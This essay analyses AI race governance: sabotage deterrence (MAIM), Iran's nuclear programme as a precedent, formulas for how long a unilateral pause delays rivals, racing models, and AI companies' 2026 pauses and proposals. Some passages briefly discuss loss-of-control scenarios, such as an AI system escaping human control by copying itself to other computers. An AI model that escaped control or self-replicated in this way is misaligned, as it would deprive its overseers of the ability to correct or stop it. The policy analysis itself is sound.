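Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making each step of the escalation ladder known in advance, placing large data centres far from cities, and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack even without an agreed ladder, and would then be more likely to misjudge the situation. This is a fair defence of having rules for sabotage, but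 it does not show that the rules would prevent a war.

James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that even very advanced AI could not guarantee a successful first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces, because the defender can hide and move its weapons and the attacker cannot test its plan. On this view, China would remain safe from conquest even if it lost the AI race, and would have much less reason to risk a war. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do, and they may be wrong. Fearon's argument also does not apply to loss of control, since nuclear weapons would not deter an AI system that nobody commands.

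Delaney puts numbers on a similar chain, with China attempting the sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then delays American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. Together these give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one researcher's judgements, but a chain can be fairly weak even when each link seems more likely than not.

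### What sabotage and bombing did in Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, which has a long enough record to test the idea. Detection worked well. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it began operating. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, about two years before Iran began enriching uranium there.

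Sabotage had a smaller effect than its fame suggests. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, interfered with the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant until many broke. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, though other experts doubted it. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium grew throughout 2010.

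An agreement produced the clearest change in breakout time, the time a state needs to make enough material for one bomb. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium, along with closer inspections, and by American estimates its breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In July 2024 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

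Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In an early, leaked assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

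Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed around 30 people in Israel. Iran also fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. In July it suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors, who had estimated before the war that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. For the rest of 2025 the inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but it also made any new attempt harder to detect.

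Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is some evidence of what force might achieve against a weaker state's AI project, but very little evidence of whether anyone would dare to use force against China.

### Are data centres easier to stop?

A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than Fordow. It normally stands above ground and needs a lot of electricity and cooling. A state under export controls would also find it hard to replace destroyed chips. If it had spent a year smuggling in 10,000 of them, it might need most of another year to do it again, so the controls make the damage from a successful attack last longer. China could replace its losses sooner because it makes some of its own chips.

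The trained model is much harder to destroy. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Iran's missing uranium poses a similar problem, but its quantity is fixed, whereas a state can copy weights as often as it likes. Even an unfinished model can survive an attack if a copy is saved elsewhere, and the state can then continue training it on other chips.

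Attacking a data centre does the most good before training ends. If the danger is a model that helps design a biological weapon, destroying the data centre afterwards achieves little, because the state can run a copy on a few dozen chips. An attack may also come too late against a system that has escaped human control, if it has already copied itself to other computers. A late attack would still hurt a state seeking decisive military power, because it would have to replace the chips it needs to run AI across its army.

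## Whether one country's rules only postpone the danger

If other governments cannot find a secret programme, or find it and don't dare to stop it, one country's restraint will not prevent the danger, because a rival will eventually build what the restrained country did not. How long that takes depends on how far behind the rival is and whether it speeds up or slows down when the restrained country stops.

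### A pause by the leader alone

Suppose the leading country would build the first dangerous system on a certain date, and a follower would build one *L* months later. The leader then pauses for *p* months while the follower carries on as before. The leader finishes *p* months late and the follower finishes on its old schedule, so the first dangerous system anywhere arrives later by

delay = the smaller of *p* and *L*.

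If only the leading country pauses, a 12-month pause delays the danger by four months if the follower is four months behind, and by seven months if it is seven months behind. The follower then gets the system eight months before the leader in the first case and five months before in the second. Extending the pause to three years would not delay the danger any further, and the follower would be ahead for longer. A six-week pause delays the danger by the full six weeks and leaves the leader in front.

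Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months, and Epoch puts the average lag for Chinese models at seven. Amodei similarly says the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A national law can therefore delay dangerous AI for longer than one company's pause can. If one American company pauses, another is a few months behind at most, whereas if a law stops them all, the next company to catch up is probably Chinese. A pause by a company that is not in the lead does not delay the first dangerous system.

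Even people who want a halt accept that one country's halt would be too short. The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls a unilateral halt by the leading country "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and continue. Lifland (2026), of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China.

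### A follower that depends on the leader

The simple formula assumes that the follower's speed stays the same when the leader stops. It might not. Let *s* be the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed, and suppose the leader pauses just before it would have built the dangerous system. The follower has *L* months of work left, which now takes *L*/*s* months, so

delay = the smaller of *p* and *L*/*s*.

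For a 12-month pause, this gives:

| Follower's speed during the pause | Delay in months if *L* = 4 | Delay in months if *L* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Unchanged | 4 | 7 |
| A quarter faster | 3.2 | 5.6 |

A follower that trains on the leader's outputs, reads its papers or steals its weights will slow down when the leader stops producing new models, because it will soon have nothing new to copy. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the best models than the American government has. If he is right, *s* could be well below 1. But nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much Chinese developers rely on any of these sources, so choosing a row of the table is mostly guesswork.

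The leader can also influence *s* by how it uses the pause. Anthropic says it is delaying its next model partly to protect the weights from theft. A pause that improves security would slow the follower both during the pause and afterwards.

The leader's progress can also speed up everyone else less directly, by giving them a reason to hurry. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses this admission against him, arguing that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too. If so, a leader that slowed down would take some pressure off the rest. This is more plausible for companies competing for the same customers than for a government that wants AI for its army.

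### A follower that sees its chance

If one country pauses, a government that had given up on the race might instead decide that it could still win, and start spending heavily on its laboratories. Researchers who lost their jobs because of the pause might move there, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that even a few of them would make a difference.

A follower that speeds up for long enough could bring the danger forward. Suppose the leader pauses two years before it would have built the dangerous system, and a follower four months behind then works 25% faster. The follower finishes its remaining 28 months of work in 22.4 months, so the system arrives more than a month earlier than it would have without the pause.

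The follower might also cut safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. (This *s* is unrelated to the speed above.) Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

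Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win instead, the result is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It will therefore leave the leader alone as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't provoke the follower, which is the lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity drops to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

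*Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger rises, too, as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut back on safety to stay just ahead of them.

Unexpectedly, the model implies that a law binding only the leader can make disaster less likely. Suppose the law requires full safety, *s* = 1, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. The follower can then win with safety just below 0.8. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster drops from 80 percent to about 20 because a team can now win without cutting safety nearly as much.

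Whether the leader's government should welcome the law depends on what it fears. If its enmity, *e*, is 1, it sees the follower's victory as no better than a disaster, so the law cuts its chance of a good outcome from 20 percent to zero. Someone who mainly worries about losing control of AI would accept the law, while someone who mainly worries about Chinese military dominance would reject it. Much of their disagreement is about the value of *e*.

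The follower in this model understands the risk and takes as much care as it can while still winning. A real government might think the risk is exaggerated and take no care. The law would then make things worse.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader. A pause is risky in this case because it helps the laggard catch up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, it may take that risk while it is still behind. Staying ahead then doesn't guarantee safety, which is a problem for those who want to win the race in order to avoid the danger.

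These are models, and there is little historical evidence. The Soviet biological weapons programme looks like a follower taking an opportunity to get ahead, but the officials who ran it may have believed they were only keeping up with a secret American programme.

### Rules that hardly slow the leader

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader stops completely. Most AI laws require much less, such as tests, audits, incident reports or stronger security for model weights. If the follower is seven months behind and a required test delays the leader by one month, the leader is still six months ahead. A security rule that prevents theft might even lengthen the lead.

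People who fear losing to China often talk as if all regulation were a pause. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance said that too many rules could destroy the AI industry just as it was starting to grow. Abiri replies that good rules often help innovation by removing uncertainty. He says companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and investment flows towards regulated markets. He also cites research on environmental law, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small.

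This is decent evidence about ordinary regulation, but weak evidence about AI rules that hold back a company's best model. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how large the effect is. It is still some evidence against the idea that safety measures never slow a company down.

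Badly written rules could also waste safety researchers' time. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short fictional scenes, includes one in which a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous, unexplored abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on a minor weakness in face recognition, because an outdated law requires a fix. The Collingridge dilemma makes the scene believable.

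Abiri's claim that leads don't last helps his argument less than he thinks. If China is always a few months behind, the United States loses little lasting advantage by slowing down, but it also can't delay the danger by more than a few months. His opponents, who say the American lead is large and valuable, have to grant that a pause could provide a useful amount of time before China caught up.

His evidence may also soon be out of date, because it describes a period when people did nearly all AI research. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate that research as soon as 2027, which would greatly speed up progress. A few months' lead might then mean a far bigger difference in what each side's systems can do.

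### The overhang objection

Another objection is that the progress delayed by a pause will happen all at once when the pause ends. AI researchers call this built-up potential an overhang. If a law bans large training runs for a year but lets companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, they can resume with a much larger run than their last one.

On the figures used earlier, the compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year on the lowest of the common estimates. The combined gain is about fifteenfold a year. After a year's ban, developers could take that gain in one jump instead of spreading it over several models and learning something from each. A dangerous system that would have appeared during the ban would still arrive later, but researchers would have had fewer of its weaker predecessors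 to study first.

The overhang is smaller if the pause also slows chip purchases and the search for better methods. Companies buy chips partly with the money that new models bring in, and they may order fewer if they can't use them for training. The benefits of some methods also appear only in large training runs, which the pause would prevent.

As a small example, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller-scale research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Lifland expects it to make up for nearly all. His group's model suggests that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates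 the effect.

Lifland gets much bigger delays from a waiting period, during which a company may not use its newest model to develop more capable ones. This works on the feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next models. His median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
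|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period are very uncertain. They assume that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Still, they suggest that what a rule stops matters more than how long the stop lasts. By these estimates, a two-week wait after each model throughout the period would delay the danger several times as much as a single six-week halt in pretraining.

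If the follower is seven months behind, the United States would probably stay ahead even with the 60-to-90-day period. If the follower is four months behind, the longest of these delays would let it overtake the United States.

### What a few months are worth

Delaying a model that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon gives defenders extra months to prepare, which is the idea behind Toner's adaptation buffer. Delay does not address the danger of decisive military power in the wrong hands, because that depends on who gets the first dangerous system. A government that fears this should not pause for longer than its lead.

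For loss of control, the value of a delay depends on what safety researchers can do with the extra time. Suppose, using an invented number, that they have a 2 percent chance each month of finding a reliable way to control the system. Four extra months would give them an 8 percent chance, seven months 13 percent, a year 22 percent and ten years 91 percent. Even the shorter delays are valuable when the alternative is a catastrophe, but anyone who thinks the problem is this hard will want an international agreement, as Lifland does. Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks careful work can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that slowing down at home could be enough.

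If one country pauses for so long that a rival builds the first dangerous system, safety research done during the pause helps only if the rival uses it. The pausing country could publish its methods, and a rival that wants to keep control of its own AI would have good reason to adopt them. But the rival might still skip a method that made its system slower or less capable.

The timing of the pause also matters. Wiblin wants the race to slow down while models are around human level, so that companies can test them, check their work and improve the techniques for controlling them. If the pause came too early, researchers would have only weak systems to study and wouldn't learn much from them. In another scene from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a frightened United States shuts down its AI laboratories and researchers move to India and Australia. One to four years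 later, the world is back where it started, except that the work is now done in countries that care less about safety. Nearly everything American safety researchers learned from weak systems during that time proves useless.

The essay presents this exact scenario as an illustration rather than a likely outcome. It leaves out export controls. If the United States banned large clusters of chips at home, it would be unlikely to want American companies to sell those chips in India, and without them laboratories there would take much longer to catch up.

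Extra time might also allow a treaty. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan takes account of the limit in the formula because the United States would not have to give up its whole lead before finding out whether China would cooperate. Timing is the hard part because few arms treaties have gone from first talks to entry into force in seven months. Negotiators would need to have done much of the work beforehand.

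Whether a deal is possible may also depend on the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain holds only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind would rather try to win. On this model, a pause that lasted almost as long as the lead could make China less willing to sign.

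### What happened when companies held back

AI companies tried unilateral restraint several times in 2026, and their experience is the closest thing to evidence on how rivals respond. This evidence is indirect because companies are not countries and none of them stopped for long.

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary promise to match more capable models with stronger safeguards, and it has loosened the policy more than once. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without defining the next safety level as fully as it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had at least defined the capabilities that would trigger that level. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it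 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This company policy relies on the postponement argument. The argument is sound for one company, since a pause by a company with no lead delays nothing. But if every company in a close race reasons this way, none of them will pause. A law that required them all to pause at the same time would solve this problem within one country.

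Anthropic kept its Mythos model from release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. By April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in cyber skill. If one American company holds back a model, the delay seems to last a few months at most before another American company catches up.

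In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

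OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not wait and released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and two more models on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls for restraint. No Chinese company seems to have announced a matching pause. But there is no sign that anyone sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped, though it would be hard to tell, since they were all already going about as fast as they could.

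Outsiders can't check much about a company's pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining its new model, and nobody outside will see the day it starts. The blog still argues that something in the schedule changed, because the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A rival government has even less reason to take a company's word, so a pause that inspectors can't verify is a poor signal to Beijing.

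### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals that would also bind their competitors. Amodei announced the six-week delay and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. He wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. It would also let the government block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports the waiting period but would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds.

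Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would therefore combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. In the formula, he wants to keep *p* small and *L* large so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken. The Chinese government will probably see this as an attempt to hold it back, which would make the cooperation Lifland wants harder to get.

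OpenAI's proposal came a few hours later. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask mainly whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ, and has begun publishing its own progress to encourage a common standard. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that races become more dangerous when rivals know each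 other's capabilities, publishing the scores could make the race more dangerous unless a common standard results.

OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In its statement, it does not say who would set the thresholds or punish a company for passing them. American companies could fill that gap by persuading Congress to act. The thresholds would work for a Chinese laboratory only if Beijing adopted them and let others check the scores.
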